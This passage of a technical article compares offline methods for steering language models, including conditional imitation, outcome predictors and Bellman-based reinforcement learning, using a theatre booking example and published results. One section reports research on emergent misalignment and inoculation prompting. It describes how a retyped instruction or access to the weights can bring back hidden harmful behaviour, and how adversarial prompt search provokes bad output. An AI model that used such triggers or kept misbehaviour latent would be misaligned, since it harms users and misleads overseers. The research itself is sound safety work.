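# Offline methods for steering language model outputs: conditional imitation versus full reinforcement learning

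## Text generation as a series of decisions learned from stored data

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process does not favour useful text, and a model trained only to predict internet writing will produce insults and wrong answers along with the other kinds of text it was trained on. Steering a model means shifting those probabilities towards text that scores well on a measure the developer cares about, such as whether a conversation leads to a booked flight or whether a comment is free of abuse.

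Offline methods learn from a fixed set of existing text that has already been scored. The model does not produce new replies for grading during training. In conditional imitation, a developer trains the model on text labelled with its outcome, then requests the good outcome. Another option is to train a predictor of the outcomes in the data and use it to adjust the model's choice of tokens during writing. Full reinforcement learning improves the model's behaviour over repeated rounds, each building on the last, and researchers disagree about how much the added complexity helps.

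To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a theatre sells tickets by chat, and a customer asks for seats on Saturday, which has sold out. Sunday has not. The theatre has kept thousands of chats in which human clerks faced this question, and it recorded which customers booked. In half of the chats, the clerk opened with "Sunday still has seats", and 50% of those customers booked. In the other half, the clerk opened with "How many do you need?", and 20% of those customers left. The rest answered that they needed two. Three in four clerks then wrote "Sorry, Saturday has sold out", and 10% of their customers booked. One in four wrote "There are two in the front row on Sunday", and 90% of their customers booked.

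### Tokens as actions

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions, in which an agent takes an action, an environment responds, and the agent acts again. Text generation fits this description well. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), the state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current text plus that token. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit, and the reward comes only at that point.

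A whole reply could also count as one action. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this alternative in *SeeUPO* and point out that a task with a single reply then becomes a contextual bandit, a one-shot choice with no later steps to plan for. But there are too many possible replies to search through them all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write passages such as 24-token ones, which can take about $10^{113}$ forms. A network can easily output a score for each of 50,257 next tokens, however. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) work with tokens for this reason in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They note that a search over whole replies usually has to sample several complete ones and then rank them.

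While the model is writing, the text grows predictably, by one token per step. When the model produces its end-of-turn token, the customer gets a turn, and the whole reply joins the state at once, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes. The reply introduces chance because the model doesn't control it. The customer might respond to the same question from the theatre with "two, please", a complaint, or silence.

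Some of what drives the customer's reply never appears in the transcript. A customer who can only come on Saturday and one who is free all weekend may write identical first messages. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gives each simulated user a profile that governs the user's replies and final decision to accept or reject, and hides this profile from the agent. Because some facts are hidden, Snell and colleagues treat dialogue as a partially observable process and use the full history of tokens in place of the missing facts. From here on, "state" means the text so far, and the customer's hidden circumstances appear only as probabilities over what the customer writes next.

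### Rewards, returns and values

A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability in state $s$. A language model is already one. The behaviour policy $\mu(a\mid s)$ is whatever produced the stored data, here the mixture of good and careless clerks. One complete chat, from first token to last, is a trajectory. Each step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$, which in the theatre is 1 for a booking and 0 everywhere else. The return is the total reward from a given step onward:

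$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Ziegler and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, and the theatre example does the same. Snell and colleagues used 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its original value.

The value of a state is the return to expect from it, and Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this depends on the policy in use. A clerk who always apologises and a clerk who always offers the front row face the same chat with different prospects. The Q-function gives the return to expect after taking a particular action in that state and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

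$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t\mid s_t=s]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The two opening lines in the theatre start with different tokens, so the first token determines the line. For the clerks, "Sunday" has a Q-value of 0.50. "How" has a Q-value of 0.24, because only 80% of customers answer and those who do book 30% of the time on average ($0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9$). Clerks used each opening half the time, so the value of the starting state is 0.37, and the advantages are +0.13 for "Sunday" and −0.13 for "How".

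Offline reinforcement learning has the usual goal of finding a policy with the highest expected return when deployed. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the problem as one where the algorithm is given a static set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and cannot collect more.

### Two Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a step through the values of the steps that can follow it. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, work with two versions. One averages over what the behaviour policy does next:

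$$Q^{\mu}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q^{\mu}(s',a')\big]$$

The other takes the best next action that the data support:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a':\,\mu(a'\mid s')>0}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

Both average over the next state $s'$, because no policy gets to pick the customer's answer. The difference lies entirely in how they treat the model's own next action $a'$. (A trained network gives almost every token some tiny probability, so in practice "supported" is a matter of degree.)

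| Expected bookings per chat | Averaging over the clerks | Best supported action |
|---|---|---|
| After the customer answers "two" | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Opening with "How" | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Opening with "Sunday" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The clerks' later mistakes lower the value that the averaging equation assigns to the opening question. A policy based on that equation therefore opens with "Sunday" and books 50% of customers, while a policy based on the best-action equation opens with "How many do you need?" and books 72%. However, taking the maximum over estimates tends to select actions whose values the network has overestimated, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors on rarely seen actions can then spread through the rest of the learned values.

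A training program learns from either equation by going through the stored steps and, at each one, moving its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the right-hand side. Each update is a Bellman backup. For the averaging version, the program can instead skip the backups and train a network to predict the returns that actually followed.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes both approaches with one template. In each of $K$ rounds, an algorithm estimates the Q-function of its current policy and uses that estimate to improve the policy. With $K=1$, it evaluates only the behaviour policy, whose actions are in the data. This is a dataset-value method, also known as one-step reinforcement learning. Full reinforcement learning runs more rounds, and from the second onward it must evaluate policies that did not produce the data.

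### Supervised fine-tuning and the penalty for drift

The simplest use of the stored chats ignores the rewards altogether. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the clerks' own words more probable, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

over the tokens in the data. Snell and colleagues include only the agent's side of each dialogue in this sum, since the model has no need to imitate the customer. Perfect training of this kind reproduces the behaviour policy, carelessness included, and the theatre's model would book 37% of customers just as the clerks did.

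Filtered fine-tuning applies the same loss to only the best-scoring examples and uses no value function. If the theatre keeps only the chats that ended in a booking, the model learns to open with "Sunday" about two times in three. When it opens with "How" and the customer answers, it offers the front row three times in four. With these choices, about 52% of customers book, well above the clerks' average.

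Methods that maximise a reward directly usually need something to hold them near ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model on human judgements of its writing, and subtracted a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this training. For a prompt $x$ and a complete reply $y$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

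where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies, and it is zero only when the two models agree. Without the penalty the policy drifts into incoherent text that happens to score well. The penalty also keeps it among the kinds of text for which the learned reward is still a sensible guide.

This problem has an exact solution:

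$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Control theorists had results of this form by the mid-2000s, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered them. The proof is short. Take the logarithm of the formula, substitute it into the definition of the KL divergence, and for any policy $\pi$ the objective turns out to equal

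$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)$$

The left-hand term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes at $\pi=\pi^{*}$ and nowhere else.

In the theatre example, suppose the customer has just answered "two", the reference model copies the clerks, and each reply's reward is its booking rate. The reference model gives the front-row offer a probability of 25%. The formula raises that to 48% with $\beta=0.8$, 71% with $\beta=0.4$, and 95% with $\beta=0.2$. A reply that the reference model would never write stays at zero whatever its reward.

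The same solution works token by token. In the form that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives, each next token has a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(Q_\beta/\beta)$, where

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]$$

and "rest" stands for the remainder of the reply as the reference model would write it. This is a kind of tilted average. For very large $\beta$ it becomes the plain average over the reference model's continuations, as in the averaging Bellman equation, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the reward of the best continuation the reference model can produce. The same tilted average over the theatre's replies, once the customer has answered, gives 0.48 at $\beta=0.4$, between the 0.30 and the 0.90 in the table.

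None of this gives a developer a way to reach $\pi^{*}$, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, but this was impractical at larger distances from that model. Practical methods differ in how they avoid computing the full sum.

### The charge against the simpler methods

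Snell and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with five conditions that a practical method for language should meet:

1. It should be easy to use, with training that is simple, stable and scalable.
2. It should be able to optimise whatever reward the user specifies, from booking a flight to avoiding rudeness.
3. It should work in interactive settings such as dialogue, as well as for single pieces of text.
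4. It should learn from existing data, without costly new conversations with people.
5. It should be temporally compositional.

In the paper's main text, temporal compositionality means improving significantly on the average behaviour in the data, beyond copying the best examples. Filtered fine-tuning can improve significantly on the average, as the theatre's 52% shows. An appendix defines the term more specifically as the ability to combine good parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory shows, which researchers also call stitching.

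Snell and colleagues judged earlier offline work on language by these conditions. Methods built on repeated Bellman backups were temporally compositional, which met the fifth condition, but they failed the first because they were complex, slow to train and sensitive to their settings. Conditional imitation and dataset-value learning were simple and stable enough to meet the first condition, but they failed the fifth because they "do not provide the temporal compositionality enjoyed by 'full' RL methods". The works cited in this second group include an earlier dialogue paper by Snell, Levine and others.

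Snell and colleagues were proposing a rival method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), and they tick all five conditions for ILQL in their summary table. The table has rows for plain and filtered fine-tuning and for online reinforcement learning, but none for conditional imitation or dataset-value learning, so the support for their criticism of those two is in the paper's text and later experiments. They also qualify that criticism, saying that such methods should not, in principle, reach the optimal policy but are often an appealing approximation in practice because they are so easy to use.

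## The case for imitating labelled outcomes and asking for the good ones

Supervised fine-tuning copies the theatre's careless clerks along with the good ones. Conditional imitation keeps the same training and adds one input, a label for how each chat turned out. A developer takes four steps:

1. Score every stored example.
2. Turn each score into a label that the network can read, such as a special token, a number or a sentence.
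3. Put the label $c$ in front of the text and train the network to predict the text that follows, by minimising $L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,c)$.
4. When the model is in use, put the best label in front of the customer's message and let the model write.

The theatre needs only two labels, "booked" and "no sale". Its bad chats stay in the training set, so the model can still learn seat names, prices and customers' questions from them. The labels separate careless habits from good ones. Supporters like the method because it needs little beyond the software that already trains language models. It doesn't require fitting a value function, running Bellman backups, or sampling and scoring new text.

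### What the label does to the policy

Suppose a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns the label $c$ with probability $p(c\mid x,y)$. The behaviour policy writes that reply with probability $\mu(y\mid x)$, so the two occur together with probability $\mu(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$. Dividing by the total probability of the label, as Bayes' rule requires, gives

$$P(y\mid x,c)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y')}$$

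The distribution $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the behaviour policy reweighted by each reply's chance of earning the label $c$. Training moves the model towards this distribution because the average loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from $P(y\mid x,c)$ to the model, which is smallest when the two match.

When a customer in the theatre example had just answered "two", the clerks offered the front row 25% of the time, and 90% of those customers booked. Front-row offers that led to a booking were therefore $0.25\times0.9=0.225$ of all cases. The clerks apologised the other 75% of the time, and 10% of those customers booked, which adds $0.75\times0.1=0.075$. Under the label "booked", the model therefore makes the front-row offer $0.225/0.300=75\%$ of the time.

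The same formula gives the policy that maximises a reward minus a penalty for drift, if the reward is $r(x,y)=\log p(c\mid x,y)$, $\beta=1$, and the reference model is the behaviour policy. The exact solution multiplies each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which here equals $p(c\mid x,y)$, as in Bayes' formula. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for written feedback. Ordinary supervised training can therefore approach the optimum without computing the sum $Z(x)$ over all possible replies, because the loss needs only the stored replies, which already occur in the right proportions.

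In exchange, the developer loses control of $\beta$. A small enough $\beta$ could raise the probability of the front-row offer to 95%, but conditioning on the "booked" label raises it only to 75%. To raise it further, the developer has to define a stricter label, which works only if the scores have finer grades than sold and unsold.

Bayes' rule applies to single tokens too. In the theatre, the chance that a chat ends in a booking after a given action is the clerks' Q-value for that action, so

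$$P(a\mid s,\text{booked})=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q^{\mu}(s,a)}{V^{\mu}(s)}$$

The model opens with "Sunday" 68% of the time ($0.5\times0.50/0.37$). Even without a trained value function, the labelled model's choices follow the clerks' Q-values, so it still favours the weaker opening. Lucky chats also get the same label as skilful ones, which can mislead the model when outcomes depend on chance.

About 52% of customers book, the same as with filtered fine-tuning. This is because filtered fine-tuning is conditional imitation trained only on the examples with the best label, and its loss is minimised by the same $P(y\mid x,c)$ for that label. With unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly, the two methods produce the same behaviour. In practice, conditional imitation can also learn from the examples that filtering discards, though experimental results differ on how much this helps.

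### A label that counts down

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied conditional imitation to Atari games and simulated robots, where rewards can arrive throughout an episode. Their label, the return-to-go, is the return $G_t$ with $\gamma=1$, and a new one precedes every state:

$$\hat R_1,\,s_1,\,a_1,\,\hat R_2,\,s_2,\,a_2,\,\dots,\,\hat R_T,\,s_T,\,a_T$$

During training, the program computes each $\hat R_t$ by adding up rewards from the stored episode. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives the last $K$ steps and learns to predict each action.

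When the model is in use, the developer sets the first label to the total reward they want. If the target is 90 points and the first move earns 10, the program writes 80 before the next state, and it keeps subtracting rewards until the episode ends. Without the subtraction, the model would still be conditioned on earning 90 more points in the last minute of the game. For a booking agent rewarded only at the end, the label stays the same throughout.

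Decision Transformer trains entirely offline. For the Atari tests, Chen and colleagues trained it on 500,000 stored steps, 1% of the play an earlier agent generated while learning. They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a full reinforcement learning method that keeps its value estimates low to guard against overestimation. Decision Transformer was competitive on three of the four games, but on Qbert it scored only 15.4 to CQL's 104.2, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On simulated walking and running robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9.

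Decision Transformer's advantage over CQL was largest when the reward came late, as it usually does in language tasks. When Chen and colleagues took data from a one-legged hopping robot and moved all the reward to the final step, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. In another test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and CQL 13.1%. CQL's Bellman backups have to pass the reward back one step at a time, whereas Decision Transformer's return label attaches the outcome to every step at once.

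Filtered imitation also does this. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on the successful key-and-door episodes, it succeeded 69.9% of the time. On eight robot tasks, copying only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, against Decision Transformer's 56.1. Filtering did badly on Atari, where there was much less data. In Breakout, a model trained on the best 10% scored 28.5, compared with 138.9 for one trained on all the data without labels and 267.5 for one trained on all the data with labels. These results suggest that labels are most useful when there are too few good examples to learn from alone.

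### Good and bad tokens from the start of training

Developers can also label a language model's pretraining text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of code, then put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, depending on which side of a threshold its score fell. The model learned to predict both the tokens and the text. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" token.

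Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three aims: text without abuse, text without personal information, and Python code that follows the language's official style guide. The data stayed fixed, so this system is strictly offline too. Besides ordinary pretraining, they compared conditional training with four alternatives:

- Filtering drops the worst-scoring documents and repeats the rest to fill the same training budget.
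- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad passages.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each passage's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the value from the score, which makes it a dataset-value method.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was also the only method that no other method beat on both unwanted content and general ability in any of the three tasks. Korbak and colleagues estimated general ability from how closely a model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The two weighted methods reduced unwanted content only slightly and damaged general ability considerably. This is some evidence for labels over a dataset-value method, though it comes from only one implementation on small models.

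Filtering was a stronger alternative. It produced the fewest style violations in code, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary pretraining when each model had 100 attempts per problem. However, it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal-information and code tasks. The trade-off resembles the one in Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, because filtering out bad documents also removes any useful material they contain.

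Labels worked better when they were present from the start of pretraining. For personal information, conditional pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), whereas ordinary pretraining on half of the tokens followed by fine-tuning on the other half scored 0.0018. The gap grew when fine-tuning covered only the last tenth of the tokens. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output. Conditional pretraining resisted these prompts far better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information, but its scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of the search, so the "good" token makes bad text less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write it.

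### Adding rounds of new samples

With a fixed dataset, the best label can mean no more than the best behaviour in that dataset. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, raised that limit by generating more data during training. Their program repeats three steps:

1. Sample replies from the current model with the best label in front of the prompt, score them, and add them to a pool.
2. Sort the whole pool by score and divide it into equal bins, each with its own reward token.
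3. Train on examples from every bin, with the bin's token as the label and a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

Quark is an online method because it samples and scores new text, and Lu and colleagues call it online reinforcement learning. Its update is still conditional imitation. They tested it on GPT-2 with five bins, using prompts that tend to draw abusive continuations and a commercial toxicity detector as the reward. They compared it mainly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm.

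The original model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts on 52.0% of prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%. Quark's text was also a little closer to ordinary English, with a perplexity of 12.47 against PPO's 14.27 (perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text). On story-writing prompts outside the training set, Quark produced toxic text for 1.8% and PPO for 4.8%.

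The same toxicity detector supplied the training reward and scored the outputs in these tests, so the human ratings are a useful check. On the original kind of prompt, raters found Quark's output less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%, with no preference in the rest. They found Quark's text more fluent, by 28% to 18%. On the story prompts, they also favoured Quark on toxicity, by 15% to 8%. Quark therefore at least matched PPO here, with fewer parameters and a shorter training time.

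Lu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When every sample came from the original model, which makes the method close to offline, the toxic share on validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. Training on only the best bin reduced the share from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the text became much more repetitive. They suspect the model overfitted to the small set of top-scoring texts.

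#### Written feedback as the label

A score leaves out most of what a reviewer knows. Luo and colleagues point out that criticism of a correct but redundant answer and criticism of a compact answer full of typing errors might both become a score of 0.8. Their feedback-conditional policy uses the criticism itself as the label. In training, the feedback comes before the question, and the model learns to write the answer that received it. At generation, the user supplies the kind of feedback they want the answer to earn.

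Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The original model wrote eight answers to each problem. They dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each of the rest. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote the feedback. This first stage is offline.

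A second stage adds online rounds. The model answers new prompts under a request for positive feedback, GPT-5-nano reviews the answers, and training continues with the feedback that the answers actually received. A poor answer to a request for praise therefore becomes an example of how to earn criticism. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

| Training | Average accuracy |
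|---|---|
| Original model | 27.0% |
| Feedback labels, offline | 28.8% |
| Filtered fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% |
| Feedback labels, then online rounds | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

GRPO is an online method that scores each new answer relative to other answers to the same question. In this experiment its scores came from GPT-5-nano, so both online methods depended on the same reviewer. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to rank them, especially since Luo and colleagues' method reached only 35.3% when they made one update per round of sampling instead of four. Asking for concise answers also made the online rounds unstable, because the answers kept getting shorter.

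Labels did less well offline, where filtered fine-tuning beat them by 1.6 points and also led on a set of general reasoning tests, 44.6% to 43.5%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the filter's access to correctness, a cleaner signal than the written comments. They still consider it a success that a model trained on both right and wrong answers came so close.

The model learned to follow the labels. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it answered 68.5% correctly under a fully positive condition and 17.1% under a fully negative one. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. But the original model had scored 63.8% on MATH500, so the positive condition raised accuracy by less than five points, while the negative one lowered it by almost 47.

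The Bayes formula helps explain this. If every reply is either right or wrong, $P(y\mid x,\text{correct})$ puts all its weight on correct replies, so a perfectly trained model would always answer correctly. But conditioning on "correct" does not give a model the reasoning it lacks on a new problem. Toxicity is easier because GPT-2 already writes plenty of harmless text, and conditioning on the label only needs to select it. This probably explains why samples from the original model were enough to produce most of Quark's improvement, but less than two of the nearly twelve points that Luo and colleagues gained in mathematics.

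*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with written feedback, counts this approach among those that preserve the most information from a reviewer. It also warns that a model trained to follow criticism may do so even when the criticism is wrong. In a system like Luo and colleagues', a reviewer who praises confident mistakes would teach the model to associate praise with confident mistakes.

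### Asking for a score the data do not contain

A user can request a better outcome than any in the data. But if a label never occurs there, the numerator and denominator of Bayes' formula are both zero, so training does not determine the answer. Luo and colleagues therefore state their result only for feedback that can occur in the data. For any other feedback, the model's behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise.

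Conditioning on outcomes sometimes generalises well. Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from Decision Transformer and measured the return it achieved. In Pong and two of the robot tasks, the requested and achieved returns matched almost perfectly across a wide range. In Seaquest, a submarine game, requesting a higher return than the best episode in the data produced scores above that episode's. They conclude only that the model can sometimes extrapolate, and one game gives little guidance on when to expect it.

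The form of the label also affects which outcomes a user can ask for. Decision Transformer takes the return as a number, so a user can enter 120 even if no stored episode scored above 100. Quark has a separate token for each of its five bins, so a user cannot ask for anything above the top bin. When the labels are sentences, a user can combine familiar words into praise that no stored answer received. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator that was trained on pictures of bananas on tables and men on surfboards, and can draw a banana surfing. Their benchmark tests did not try new combinations of praise, however, because they drew the positive conditions from feedback already in the training data.

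Quark improves on the original data more reliably by collecting better examples. Its bins are relative to the current pool, so as the pool improves, the top token represents better text. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell in every bin over the course of training, including the worst. A developer who has to stay offline cannot collect new examples and can rely only on the network's extrapolation.

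### Labels for unwanted behaviour

Since 2025, alignment researchers have also used labels in reverse, by naming an unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the name out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before each example. Without the instruction, the model almost always answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

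They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, gives hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced these answers, although the model still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples more probable to the model, so the loss is smaller and training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour elsewhere.

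In conditional pretraining, Korbak and colleagues' model saw both good and bad tokens, so it could learn what each stood for. In the Spanish experiment, however, every training example carried the instruction, so the model never trained on a prompt without it, which was the case that mattered later. The outcome depended on the model reverting to its earlier behaviour. It also depended on the instruction's wording, since a meaningless string in its place did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, recommend trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour.

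According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has used the method on commercial models, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The method's obvious weakness is that a user can type the instruction back in.

One of several attempted repairs, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions to the training set. This brings inoculation closer to Korbak and colleagues' design, because the model is now also trained on what should follow when the label is absent. Africa and Holmes tested a version of this mixture on three open models of around 30 billion parameters. When they put the original instruction back in the prompt, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative.

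Africa and Holmes's own solution uses a new token that users cannot type. They train the token to stand for the bad behaviour, use it as the label during fine-tuning, and delete it before release. Afterwards, the typed instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. But the method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and an attacker with access to the weights could bring back much of the bad behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that deleting the token hides the behaviour but leaves it in the network.

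In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues introduced their label earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a special quarantine context in which AI systems may misbehave, then fine-tuned it on risky advice marked with the quarantine token. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. Misalignment on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%. Plain inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on other subjects. The results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the quarantine instructions could bring the bad behaviour back.

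In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues insert a tag for potentially unsafe content into the pretraining text. Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against their 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.8% for a standard one, but the improvement reflects the combined effect of the tags, filtered data, rewritten web pages and examples of refusals. The tag also guides generation. Because it is an ordinary token, the model gives it a probability at every step, which serves as a running estimate of whether the text is turning harmful. A search procedure compares possible continuations and favours those after which the tag is least likely.

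## The case for predicting outcomes and adjusting token choice during generation

In Maini and colleagues' system, one network both writes the text and estimates whether it is turning harmful. A dataset-value method uses a separate network to predict outcomes. A developer trains this predictor on unfinished texts from the stored data, so that it learns how texts with a given beginning tended to end, and leaves the language model unchanged. As the model writes, the software runs the predictor on the likely next tokens and shifts the probabilities towards those that usually led to good endings.

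Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, gave a simple version of the method. To train the predictor, they cut each labelled text after every token and gave each fragment the label of the finished text. A formal sentence of ten tokens therefore becomes ten training examples, all labelled "formal". The predictor can be small, and theirs were mostly LSTMs, an older and cheaper type of network than a transformer. Generation then repeats five steps for every token:

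1. The language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The program keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
3. It adds each of these to the text in turn, and the predictor estimates the chance that the finished text will have the desired quality.
4. It multiplies the two numbers for each token and rescales the products so that they add up to one.
5. It draws the next token from the new probabilities.

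With three candidate tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Model's probability | Predicted success | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, the chance of success if the model continues without guidance. In the notation used for the theatre, this is the value $V^{\mu}(s)$, and the predicted successes are the Q-values. With perfect predictions, FUDGE therefore follows the same policy as a model trained on "booked" labels. Any advantage of a separate predictor must come from learning better in practice or from allowing adjustments that a label doesn't.

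Predicting the end of the text matters because a token's benefit may not appear until later. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the model had to complete a couplet with a line that rhymed with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, writing "clear" would have put the rhyme on the eighth. The model wrote "pretty" first, which moved "clear" to the tenth.

Yang and Klein also compared FUDGE with a form of conditional imitation. They fine-tuned the same base model, GPT-2 Medium, on text with labels for the desired qualities placed in front. Given 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's closing couplets, FUDGE produced a second line with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time. The labelled model did so 21% of the time, and the unguided model never did. When the models had to write about a given topic, human raters judged 76% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 24%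 of the labelled model's. However, the labelled model had trained on text written by GPT-2, which Yang and Klein suspect made it repetitive. It might have done better with human text.

For the couplets, Yang and Klein used three predictors, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and added their log-probabilities. Adding them treats the three qualities as independent, which is only roughly true, but it lets a developer add a new requirement without retraining anything else. The predictors need only the language model's output probabilities, so a developer can replace the model with a better one that uses the same tokens.

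### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Snell and colleagues group FUDGE with earlier decoders by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) and by Holtzman and colleagues (2018), since all of them guide a model with estimates of how text in the data turned out. Holtzman and colleagues' decoder kept several candidate texts at once and used discriminators (networks that tell good text from bad) to reorder them. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) write in *GeDi* that the discriminator had to process every candidate token, so the computation grew with the number of tokens considered. FUDGE limits that computation by considering only 200 tokens.

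GeDi removes the limit by using a labelled language model as the predictor. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on text with a code for the wanted class, $c$, or the unwanted one, $\bar c$. At each step, the small model computes the probability of every next token under both codes, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that the text belongs to the wanted class:

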